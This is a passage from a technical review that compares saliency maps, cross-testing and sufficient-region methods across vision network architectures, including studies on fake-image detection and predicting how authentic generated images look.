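These results do not show how similar the networks' maps are to each other. If people marked both a face and a hand, one network's map might highlight the face and another's the hand, and both could match the human map equally well. Using each detector's best method also means comparing maps that come from different formulas.

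A single training run can still reveal a large difference between two particular networks. The real photographs in Kuturin and colleagues' collection were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files, so a detector could tell them apart by traces of the file format. The researchers trained one head on a PE-Core backbone and one on a DINOv3 backbone. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, the PE-Core detector's score fell by 0.274, out of a maximum of 1, while the DINOv3 detector's fell by only 0.032. In a related experiment with three seeds per setting, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.028, so chance in training the head is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.24. But both backbones are vision transformers, so the cause may be their pretraining rather than their architecture.

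### Predicting how authentic an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson investigated whether a network that predicts people's judgements can show which parts of an image those judgements depend on. They used AIGCIQA2023, a set of 2,400 AI-generated images. Twenty-five participants had rated each image from 1 to 5 for authenticity (how natural it looked) and separately for quality. The researchers removed 1,033 images whose prompts asked for unrealistic content, such as illustrations. The networks had to predict each remaining image's average authenticity rating, rescaled to 0–100.

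Every image in the collection is generated, so the networks learned to predict how real an image looks to people, not whether it is real. A fake-image detector can also use traces that people can't see, such as those left by the file format, so the results may not apply to detectors.

The six backbones were VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins is a ResNet-50 trained without labels to encode two altered versions of the same picture similarly. The other five were trained on labelled images. Each head was trained on about 950 images.

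No network could predict the ratings perfectly, because the participants disagreed with each other. To estimate the limit, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two groups and correlated the groups' average ratings, which gave 0.50. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 2 × 0.50/1.50 = 0.67 for the average over all 25 participants. The square root of this, 0.82, is the highest correlation a network could be expected to reach. The best architectures reached 0.62 and 0.63, and the weakest reached 0.50.

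### Authenticity or quality

People who found an image authentic usually also rated its quality highly. The two average ratings had a correlation of 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by measuring only sharpness, noise and other aspects of quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested for this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict of each. If $A$ is the authenticity rating, $P$ the network's prediction and $Q$ the quality rating, it is

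$$r_{AP\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{AP}-r_{AQ}\,r_{PQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{PQ}^2)}}$$

If the predictions are related to authenticity only through quality, $r_{AP}$ equals the product $r_{AQ}\,r_{PQ}$ and the partial correlation is zero. For VGG-16, the product is 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51, close to the measured 0.54. For Barlow Twins, it is 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.50, well below the measured 0.62. The table gives the averages over the ten heads. (The last column averages the partial correlations of the individual heads, so putting the other averages into the formula gives slightly different values.)

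| Architecture | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Partial correlation with authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The two VGGs' predictions contained almost no information about authenticity beyond quality, and their partial correlations did not differ significantly from zero. Yet both predicted authenticity better than EfficientNet-B3. Ranking the networks by accuracy would not have shown how little information the VGGs' predictions contained beyond quality.

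The other four architectures did not learn much about authenticity either. A partial correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation that remains after removing quality. The quality ratings are noisy, so removing them leaves some real quality behind, which may account for part of the 0.15 to 0.24 correlations. But much of the remaining variation in authenticity is probably disagreement among participants, which no network could predict. Both problems affect all six architectures, so they do not explain why the VGGs scored lower.

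VGG may differ from the other architectures because of where the researchers attached the heads. VGG's heads received 4,096 values from its large fully connected layers, which were pretrained to recognise objects. The other architectures' heads received the averaged output of the convolutional layers. VGG's convolutional layers may contain information about whether an image is real or generated that its fully connected layers discard. Attaching a head directly to VGG's convolutional layers would test this.

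Even so, this is some of the best evidence in the study that the networks use different strategies, because it comes from their predictions and doesn't depend on any saliency method. It concerns the kind of information the networks use and doesn't show where in the image that information is.

### Ten heads on one backbone

Before computing saliency maps, Re Depaolini and Hasson pruned each network by switching off feature maps in its last convolutional layer one at a time. At each step they chose the feature map whose removal most reduced the prediction error on the test images, and they stopped when no removal reduced it further. They wanted the saliency maps to reflect only the feature maps that mattered for the prediction.

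Pruning made a considerable difference to some networks. Barlow Twins' correlation with the ratings of the test images rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that this does not measure how well the network would do on new images, because the pruning used those same ratings. For the same reason, the saliency maps describe pruned networks that had been adjusted to the images being explained. Pruning each head separately might make the maps more or less similar, and comparing maps from before and after pruning would show which.

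The table gives the average agreement between the ten pruned networks of each architecture.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, top-5% overlap | LIME, correlation | LIME, top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
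| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

All the overlaps were far above the 0.026 expected from scattered random pixels. For four of the architectures, the ten Grad-CAM maps were almost identical, though this is less impressive because the backbones were frozen.

DenseNet-161 had the least stable Grad-CAM maps, but its LIME maps were as stable as VGG-16's. The choice of layer could explain this. The researchers took DenseNet-161's Grad-CAM maps from its last convolution, which, as in DenseNet-201, produces only a small part of the head's input (48 of 2,208 channels). If a head's predictions depend mainly on the other channels, its weights for these 48 may vary from run to run with little effect on the predictions. Pruning also removed about 41% of the 48, and it may have removed different ones for different heads. LIME works from the final output, so its maps reflect all the channels.

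EfficientNet-B3 is a more convincing case of instability, because it had the lowest agreement under LIME and the second lowest under Grad-CAM. The poor fit of LIME's linear formula alone probably doesn't explain the low LIME agreement, because the fit was just as poor for ResNet-152, whose LIME maps had an average correlation of 0.86. The formula accounted for 44% of the variation in EfficientNet-B3's output, compared with 60% for VGG-16.

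The paper's abstract nevertheless lists EfficientNet-B3 and Barlow Twins as the architectures with particularly stable maps, but the paper's own figures contradict this for EfficientNet-B3. The claim may come from confusion with another result. In these two architectures, images that people rated as more authentic tended to have more similar Grad-CAM maps across the ten heads, with correlations of 0.25 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.31 for Barlow Twins. In the other four, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.12.

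High agreement between the Grad-CAM maps did not mean that a prediction was accurate. Across images, the correlation between agreement and prediction error was no stronger than −0.14 for any architecture, and it was never significant.

The paper is also unclear about what varied between the ten heads. One passage describes them as differing only in their starting weights and the order of the training images, but others describe ten random splits of the data. The researchers had maps from all ten heads for the same test images, which would be practically impossible if each split had drawn a new 10% for testing. They probably kept the test set fixed and redrew the training and validation sets, so any two heads would have shared about 78% of their training images. In that case, the agreement figures reflect differences in data as well as in seeds, and changing only the seed would probably give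 higher agreement for EfficientNet-B3 and DenseNet-161.

### Agreement between the six architectures

For each image, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged ten Grad-CAM maps per architecture and correlated the averages between architectures. These correlations were low to moderate, and much lower than those within architectures, even though averaging tends to raise correlations. The maps from ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 and Barlow Twins tended to correlate positively with each other, while the VGGs' maps differed from theirs. Top-k overlap showed the same pattern.

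The difference in the VGGs' Grad-CAM maps may be related to the finding that the VGGs relied on quality. But their maps also come from a finer grid than the other networks' maps, which can by itself make maps differ. The VGGs are also the only networks with large fully connected layers between the convolutions and the head. Grad-CAM cannot show which of these differences matters.

The other two methods, multiscale pixel masking and LIME, do not depend on a layer's grid. Masking, which covers squares of three sizes, gave average correlations near zero between architectures, except for 0.35 between VGG-16 and VGG-19. LIME also gave low agreement overall, with the highest value again between the two VGGs. Grid size therefore can't be the only reason the VGGs' maps resemble each other. The positive correlations among the other four networks under Grad-CAM are more doubtful, since they largely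 disappeared under masking. Those networks' smooth 7 × 7 maps may have contributed to the correlations.

The near-zero values under masking alone do not show that the architectures rely on different regions. Masking was so slow that the researchers used only one head per architecture for this comparison, and they did not measure agreement between heads. If two heads on the same backbone also gave unrelated masking maps, the maps would be mostly noise, and agreement between architectures would be near zero even if they relied on the same regions. The 0.35 for the VGGs shows that their maps contain more than noise, but there is no such check for the other architectures.

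LIME provides stronger evidence of a difference, because its maps agreed well between heads on the same backbone and poorly between backbones. However, its formula captured only about half of the variation in the networks' outputs, and the researchers did not run randomisation tests on their networks for any of the three methods.

The averages also obscure large differences between images in how closely the networks' Grad-CAM maps match. For some images, the maps of different architectures were strongly correlated, and under masking some images reached correlations above 0.5.

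The architectures also differed in accuracy. Barlow Twins had a root mean square error of 7.1 points on the 100-point scale, while ResNet-152's was 9.9, so some of the differences between their maps could come from how much each had learned about the task. However, DenseNet-161's error was 7.5, close to that of Barlow Twins, and the two networks' masking maps still had almost no correlation on average.

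### Architecture or pretraining

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that we cannot assume any single architecture's maps show what people's judgements depend on. This seems justified, because networks that predicted the ratings about equally well had different maps, and the study offers no way to decide which map is closer to the cues people use.

The differences between architectures could come from the pretraining, because there was only one pretrained backbone per architecture. The retraining tested only the stability of the head, so a conclusion about architecture itself would need more evidence.

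Two pairs of backbones allow a rough comparison of the effects of layout and pretraining. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have similar layouts but different pretrained weights, and their maps were the most similar under both masking and LIME, which suggests that layout has some effect. ResNet-152 and Barlow Twins both have ResNet layouts, but ResNet-152 was pretrained with labels and Barlow Twins without them, and their masking maps were nearly unrelated. This suggests that the pretraining method also has an effect, although the two networks differ in depth as well.

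### What the ensembles add

Since the architectures disagreed, Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the predictions of all sixty networks, a method called bagging, and tested the result on held-out images. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.73, compared with an average of 0.64 for individual Barlow Twins networks, the best of the six in this experiment. The typical error fell from 7.0 to 6.0 points. Stacking, which combines the sixty predictions using learned linear weights, did about as well, with a correlation of 0.71 and an error of 6.1.

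Some improvement would be expected from averaging alone, even if all sixty networks used the same information. If single networks have a correlation of $r$ with the ratings and $\rho$ with each other, the average of $n$ of them has a correlation of

$$r_n=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

For ten Barlow Twins networks, with $r=0.64$ and $\rho=0.91$, this is about 0.67. The ensemble's 0.73 is higher, even though most of its members came from weaker architectures. This suggests that the architectures contribute partly different information, or at least make different errors. A comparison with ten averaged Barlow Twins networks would show how much of the gain comes from mixing architectures, but the paper doesn't report one.

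The researchers also made masking maps for the whole ensemble. In their examples, these maps separated the parts of an image that raised its predicted authenticity from those that lowered it. The researchers tried LIME as a faster substitute, but its maps correlated with the ensemble's masking maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

The ensemble predicts better than the individual networks, but a map of it does not resolve the disagreement between the architectures. Like an average of several maps, it can highlight a combination of regions that no single network uses.

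### Detectors with repeated runs

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) have already trained forty fake-image detectors of the kind needed to compare saliency maps within and between architectures. In *CYBORG*, they trained DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Xception ten times each on the same 1,821 images to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Each run started from ImageNet weights and used ordinary training. They repeated the training to measure how much accuracy varied between runs. They have released their trained models.

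Crum, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *Explain To Me*, propose comparing networks of the same architecture by measuring how similar their saliency maps are when they are trained independently with the same method and data. They illustrate this with ten ResNets. In their view, a well-trained network should have stable maps, because stability suggests that separate training runs arrive at the same evidence. But the maps could also be stable because the networks started from the same ImageNet weights.

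Both groups also trained networks with human guidance, which penalises a network when its saliency map differs from the areas people marked. This pushes all the networks towards the same map and would probably raise agreement within and between architectures. A comparison of architectures should therefore use the networks trained without guidance. Boyd and colleagues' set could be used for ResNet, but it includes neither VGG nor EfficientNet.

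## Showing one network the regions another relied on

A correlation between two saliency maps measures how alike the maps are, but not whether their differences matter to either network's output. One map of a bird may highlight the head and another the wing, even though both networks would recognise the bird from either part. Cross-testing checks this by using one network's saliency map to select regions of an image, hiding the rest, and measuring how a second network responds. If the second network still recognises the bird, it can use the evidence selected by the first network's map. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the maps of different architectures agreed poorly, but a cross-test might still have found that VGG-16 could predict the ratings from the regions highlighted in ResNet-152's maps.

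### How cross-testing works

Jiang, Khorram and Li introduced cross-testing in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and 13 networks with accuracies between 74.5% and 82.1%:

- VGG19 and ResNet50, two older convolutional networks
- three further versions of ResNet50, trained with newer ways of altering the training images
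- ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers
- the transformers Swin-T, Nest-T, DeiT-S and PiT-S
- the transformers DeiT-S-distilled, PiT-S-distilled and LeViT-256, which learned partly by imitating the outputs of a convolutional network (a technique called distillation)

For each image, they computed one network's saliency map with iGOS++, a method that searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output. They then took a heavily blurred copy of the image and restored the original pixels in steps, starting with the most salient. After each step, they recorded the probability that a second network gave to the class. If $p_t$ is this probability after $t$ of $T$ steps, the insertion score is the area under the curve:

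$$s=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_t+p_{t+1})$$

Suppose there are four steps and the probabilities are 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The score is 0.76, because the second network recognises the object as soon as the first quarter of the pixels has been restored. If the probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.36.

Some networks are more confident than others on every image, so the researchers rescaled the scores. With $c$ as a network's average confidence on full images and $b$ as its average on fully blurred ones, the rescaled score is

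$$\bar s=\frac{s-b}{c-b}$$

It can exceed 1 if a network is more confident on partly restored images than on full ones. The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse, blurring the most salient pixels first, but based their main comparison on insertion.

### Scores within and between families

The table gives the rescaled insertion scores for six of the networks. Each column is the network whose maps selected the pixels, and each row is the network that received them.

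| Tested network | VGG19's maps | ResNet50's maps | ConvNeXt-T's maps | Swin-T's maps | DeiT-S's maps | DeiT-S-distilled's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
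| DeiT-S-distilled | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

VGG19 and ResNet50 responded well to each other's maps, but much less well to those of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and DeiT-S. The newer networks, however, responded well to the maps of the two older ones. Two of Jiang and colleagues' examples show the same asymmetry. When only the regions in Swin-T's map of a bakery were visible, Swin-T gave the correct class a probability of 0.83, but VGG19 gave it only 0.08. When only the regions in VGG19's map of a spoonbill were visible, all six networks in the example gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.80. The researchers conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use.

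The scores also depend on how good the maps are and how easily the tested network recognises a partly blurred picture. VGG19's maps scored above 0.80 on every other network. Swin-T responded better to them (0.82) than to the maps of DeiT-S (0.79), a transformer like Swin-T. The paper states that Swin-T is more similar to other transformers than to convolutional networks, but Swin-T did not respond better to the maps of the other undistilled transformers than to those of VGG19 and ResNet50.

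Averaging both directions largely cancels these effects. The average score is then 0.84 within the two pairs (VGG19 with ResNet50, and Swin-T with DeiT-S) and 0.79 between them. The families seem to differ, but less than one might conclude from the 0.65 in the first row.

The choice of saliency method also matters. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on eight networks with Score-CAM, and the seven networks other than VGG19 all scored higher with VGG19's maps than with their own. ConvNeXt-T, for example, scored 0.75 with VGG19's maps and 0.63 with its own. No network can share VGG19's strategy more closely than it shares its own, so the higher scores must come from better maps. The researchers consider Score-CAM less reliable than iGOS++ for this test.

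With iGOS++, every network responded best to its own maps. Part of that advantage may come from the search, which adjusts each mask to the network it explains. *Learn to Rank* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It trained an explainer, a separate program that produces saliency maps, for one vision transformer and applied it to another. Map quality fell less than it did with a method that optimises each map separately. Maps optimised one by one may therefore contain more detail specific to a single network.

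### Any one part, or several together

Hiding part of an image can fail to reveal what a network relies on. In the earlier example of the forged face, the network added up weighted traces from the two eyes, so covering one eye lowered the output by that eye's weight. Suppose instead that the network takes the stronger of the two traces:

$$f=\max(z_1,z_2)$$

If both traces have strength 1, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if only the left eye is covered, since $\max(0,1)=1$, or only the right, since $\max(1,0)=1$. It falls to 0 only if both are covered. An occlusion map made by covering one eye at a time would therefore be blank at both eyes, although either eye alone is enough for the full output.

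The gradient can mislead here too. If $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0.99$, the gradient is $(1,0)$, although the right eye alone would preserve 99% of the output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also distinguishes pixels that an output is sensitive to from pixels that are sufficient to preserve it.

A minimal sufficient region is a set of pixels that preserves the network's decision on its own, but no longer does if any of them are removed. The table compares three ways of combining two traces of strength 1. In the table, a region counts as sufficient if it preserves at least 90% of the output. A sub-explanation is a subset of such a region that still preserves at least 50%.

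| Formula | Output with one eye covered | Minimal sufficient regions | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(z_1,z_2)$ | 1 | Left eye; right eye | 0 |
| $(z_1+z_2)/2$ | 0.5 | Both eyes together | 2 |
| $\min(z_1,z_2)$ | 0 | Both eyes together | 0 |

In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the first formula is disjunctive and the second compositional.

Differences of this kind can also make cross-testing asymmetric. Suppose network A uses only the left eye and network B takes the maximum over both eyes. A's map selects the left eye, and B responds fully to it. B's map might select the right eye, and A doesn't respond to that. Jiang and colleagues would expect this pattern if VGG19 used a subset of the newer networks' features.

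### Counting sub-explanations

To measure how real networks combine evidence, Jiang and colleagues divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They then looked for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence in its class when everything else was blurred. They used a beam search, which keeps only a few promising combinations at each step rather than trying them all. From each set they removed one patch at a time, continuing from every reduced set until the confidence fell below half of its original value, and counted the reduced sets.

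| Network | Minimal sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Sub-explanations keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

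Swin-T and DeiT-S had far more sub-explanations than the ResNets, so their confidence fell more gradually as patches were removed. Larger regions account for some of the difference in the number of sub-explanations, because a region of eight patches contains 254 smaller selections and a region of six contains only 62. But ConvNeXt-T had thousands of sub-explanations even though its regions were small.

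The newer ResNet50s and the distilled transformers fit the description "disjunctive" best because they had many small regions. VGG19 and ResNet50 fit it less well because their regions were nearly as large as DeiT-S's and they had fewer alternatives per image than Swin-T or DeiT-S. These results are averages over thousands of images, but the researchers found that all the networks used similar evidence on many individual images.

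Unlike the cross-testing comparison between families, the counts come with a measure of variation between seeds. Jiang and colleagues trained five of the architectures with three seeds each. Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations (standard deviation 488 between runs) and ResNet50 averaged 214 (standard deviation 68), a difference far too large to come from the seed.

These counts are the evidence for the effect of batch normalization mentioned earlier. In a ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters, replacing layer normalization with batch normalization reduced the number of sub-explanations from 3,090 to 673. In a similarly modified Swin-T, the number fell from 4,276 to 943. Batch normalization rescales each channel separately, and the researchers suggest that this lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction. In their measurements of the last block, the strongest channels stood out more with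 batch normalization, which fits this explanation.

### What distillation changes

DeiT-S-distilled has nearly the same layout as DeiT-S, but it was also trained to imitate a convolutional network. Distillation reduced the average number of sub-explanations from 3,731 to 432, over three seeds for each network. Networks with similar layouts can therefore combine evidence very differently because of how they were trained.

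Jiang and colleagues also conclude from cross-testing that distillation brings transformers closer to convolutional networks. VGG19 scored 0.70 with DeiT-S's maps and 0.79 with DeiT-S-distilled's, and ResNet50's score rose from 0.76 to 0.84. But scores for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T also rose about half as much, so the distilled network's maps seem better for networks in general. DeiT-S and DeiT-S-distilled responded equally well to VGG19's maps. Cross-testing therefore gives only modest support for the claim that distillation makes a transformer rely on the same regions as a convolutional network.

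### Passing selected features to other architectures

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, multiplied each image by a saliency map to darken unimportant pixels, then measured how many of the resulting images other networks classified correctly. The maps came from EfficientNet-B7 or a vision transformer (ViT), and the other networks were EfficientNet-B6 and B5.

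The maps came from Grad-CAM and a version of Soundness Saliency, which searches for a mask that keeps the network's output stable when content from other images replaces the unselected pixels.

| Input | Source network's own accuracy | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 78.4% (B7); 89.9% (ViT) | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Soundness Saliency from B7 | 74.1% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
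| Soundness Saliency from ViT | 88.8% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Grad-CAM from B7 | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Grad-CAM from ViT | 58.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |

With Soundness Saliency, EfficientNet-B6 lost 2.3 percentage points when shown features from B7 and 4.0 when shown features from the transformer. B5 lost 3.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. The researchers conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data.

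The poor Grad-CAM results are not evidence against this conclusion, because B7's own accuracy also dropped by almost 20 points on the features its Grad-CAM maps selected, about as much as B6's and B5's. The selection had removed information that B7 itself needed.

The good results with Soundness Saliency are harder to interpret because Kadir and colleagues do not report how much of each image the maps kept, and did not compare the maps with random masks of the same size. If a map keeps most of an image, almost any competent network will recognise what is left.

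### The size and location of sufficient regions

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared the sufficient regions themselves. They examined 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They found the regions with ReX, a program that needs only a network's inputs and outputs.

ReX divides the image into four parts at random and covers every combination of parts with a constant value. If the network still gives the original label, ReX divides the visible parts further and repeats the test. Pixels that often appear in successful combinations receive a high responsibility score. After 20 rounds with different divisions, ReX starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the network returns the original label. The result is approximately minimal, since finding an exact solution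 would take too long.

The average size of these regions varied widely between architectures.

| Architecture | Average region in the three networks, as a share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (a very large vision transformer) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The differences between architectures were statistically significant, as were those between the three networks within every architecture except Inception. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small regions of the large networks may be a sign of overfitting. They also raise the possibility that a small region shows that a network handles blank surroundings well. The networks also differed in their pretraining data, which may account for part of the gap.

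The researchers compared the locations of the regions using the most accurate network of each architecture. For pairs of these networks, they calculated the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. The average ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT Large. In a picture of a seashell, the region for ResNet-152 shared no pixels with another network's region.

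Dice coefficients depend on size as well as location. EVA Giant's regions cover about 5.4% of the image and Inception V4's about 23%. Even if the smaller region always lay inside the larger one, the coefficient would be only

$$\frac{2\times5.4}{5.4+23}=0.38$$

Two scattered random selections of these sizes would have a coefficient of about 0.09, so 0.14 is much closer to chance than to complete agreement. The selections for EVA Giant and ViT Large are more similar in size, and their coefficient of 0.25 is also closer to the chance level (0.07) than to the maximum (0.71). Differences in size therefore don't fully explain the low overlap.

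The study's other measure, the Hausdorff distance, is less helpful. It measures how far the most distant pixel in either region lies from the other region. Inception V4 was the most distant from both EVA Giant and ConvNeXt, at about 139 pixels. But a large region with one remote corner has a high Hausdorff distance from a small region even if it contains the whole small region.

A more basic problem is that an image usually has several sufficient regions. ReX can find more than one, but Kelly and colleagues compared only the one ranked highest. Suppose two networks both compute $\max(z_1,z_2)$, and the search returns the left eye for one and the right eye for the other. The Dice coefficient is then 0, although the networks are identical. Cross-testing would avoid this mistake, since both networks would respond fully to either eye. The same caution applies to *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which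 found that different architectures often had different sufficient regions even when the masks preserved their outputs about equally well.

### The effect of masking

All these methods show networks pictures unlike those they were trained on. A network may fail on such a picture because of the unfamiliar blur or blank areas, even if the visible region is one it normally relies on. It may also succeed because of the mask's shape, since a mask that follows the outline of a bird might be enough on its own to identify the bird.

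In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) hid most of a photograph of an ibex by replacing pixels with a constant value, and searched for the pixels that EfficientNet-V2 needed to label it "ibex". They repeated this with different values, and each time the network kept the label although no part of the animal was visible.

The masking method also affected Jiang and colleagues' counts. When they filled the hidden patches with a constant instead of a blur, ConvNeXt-T's sub-explanations fell from 5,360 to 769 and Swin-T's from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. ResNet50 still had the fewest, but by a much smaller margin. Swin-T needed larger regions than ResNet50 with the blur (8.0 patches against 7.3) but smaller ones with the constant (7.0 against 7.7).

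To avoid choosing a masking value, Chanchal and colleagues set the activations for the hidden area to zero after each stage of a convolutional network, so the value filling that area has little effect on later layers. Some effect remains at the edges, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels. The regions they found this way overlapped little with those found by masking, with Dice coefficients of at most 0.47. Regions found with different masking values had coefficients of 0.56 to 0.78 with each other.

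They then passed the regions between ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY, another convolutional network. Regions from their method kept the label on the receiving network more often than regions from masking, by up to 22%. One competing method also had a high transfer rate, but its regions were more than three times as large as the next largest and covered most of the image. Transfer rates are therefore comparable only between regions of similar size.

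Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what surrounds it, so a region that is sufficient on a blank background may not be in an ordinary photograph. Chanchal and colleagues pasted their regions into photographs of other classes of object. Even regions that had preserved over 90% of the network's original confidence kept their label in only about 20% of the new pictures, partly because the network can label the other object in the picture instead.

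The results also depend on the threshold for sufficiency. Kelly and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues' criterion does not require the original class to remain the most probable. If a network gives "fox" a probability of 0.30 on the full image, a region on which it gives "fox" 0.27 counts as sufficient even if it now gives "dog" 0.50. ReX requires the original class to remain the most probable, but it accepts regions on which the network has very little confidence. A careful study would require both the same label and a minimum confidence.

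### Evidence a network can use and evidence it does use

A successful cross-test shows that the second network can use a region when little else is visible. It doesn't show that the network relies on that region when it receives the full image. Suppose a network follows this rule:

$$f=\begin{cases}z_2&\text{if the right eye is visible}\\z_1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On full images, the network's output depends only on the right eye. If a cross-test shows only the left eye, the network uses $z_1$ instead and passes. A network that computes $\max(z_1,z_2)$ would also pass. If both eyes were visible but the trace was missing from the right one, the maximum would still be 1, while the first network would output 0.

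Failure also does not prove that a network ignores the regions it was shown. A network that averages the two traces uses the left eye in every image, but it outputs only 0.5 when shown the left eye alone. Compositional networks may therefore score low when a map selects too few parts, even if they use every part it selects.

### Retrained copies as a baseline

Kelly and colleagues, Kadir and colleagues and *What Pixels Are Enough?* used pretrained networks and did not retrain them with new seeds. Kelly and colleagues included three networks per architecture, but these were different versions rather than repeated runs. Jiang and colleagues cross-tested retrained copies of five architectures, with three seeds each, but did not compare the results with the scores between architectures.

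The average insertion score between copies was 0.87 for Swin-T, 0.93 for DeiT-S and 0.96 for DeiT-S-distilled. These averages may include each copy's response to its own maps, which would raise them, and the reported spread suggests that they do. Three copies give nine combinations of map and network, three of which are self-tests. If the self-tests for Swin-T score 0.943, as the published network does, the other six must average 0.832 for the mean to be the reported 0.869. The standard deviation would then be 0.052, which matches the reported value.

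This estimate puts the scores between architectures in a different light. Swin-T scored 0.94 with its own maps, about 0.83 with those of a retrained copy, and 0.82 with those of VGG19. Most of the drop therefore occurs without any change of architecture. VGG19's maps work well on every network, however, so a fair comparison has to include both directions. If $s_{ab}$ is the average score of architecture $a$'s networks with architecture $b$'s maps, and $s_{aa}$ and $s_{bb}$ are averages over different runs of one architecture, the gap is

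$$G=\tfrac12(s_{aa}+s_{bb})-\tfrac12(s_{ab}+s_{ba})$$

For Swin-T and DeiT-S, the average score without self-tests is about 0.86 within architectures and 0.82 between them, so $G$ is about 0.04. If the reported averages already exclude self-tests, $G$ is 0.08. For DeiT-S and DeiT-S-distilled, $G$ is about zero, or 0.03 without the correction. These two networks can use each other's regions almost as well as retrained copies of one network can use each other's, although their sub-explanation counts show that they combine evidence differently. These figures are rough because the scores between architectures come from published networks, while the scores within architectures come from the researchers' own training runs.

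VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of VGG19's low score with ConvNeXt-T's maps (0.65) is due to architecture. If retrained VGG19s scored 0.90 with each other's maps, most of the drop would come from differences between the two kinds of network, including their training methods. If they scored 0.70, most of the drop would occur even between training runs of VGG19.

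A baseline for sufficient regions would need two parts. Running ReX on the same network with different random divisions would show how much the region varies because of the search. Running it on copies of the network retrained with different seeds would show how much more the region varies because of the seed. Overlap between architectures would have to be lower still to be evidence that architecture affects which regions are sufficient.

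## Evidence from errors, internal representations and removed cues

There is a good case that networks trained on the same data largely converge on one strategy, although studies that compare saliency maps between architectures mostly find low agreement. Networks with very different architectures tend to fail on the same images, and their internal activations are often similar. Neither finding depends on a saliency method. A more direct test of strategy is to remove one cue, such as colour, from every image and measure how much accuracy falls.

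### Errors on the same images

Two networks that use the same strategy should find the same images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, test for this with error consistency, the agreement between two networks on individual images beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Only whether each network was right or wrong on an image counts. If the networks have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make their errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

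$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

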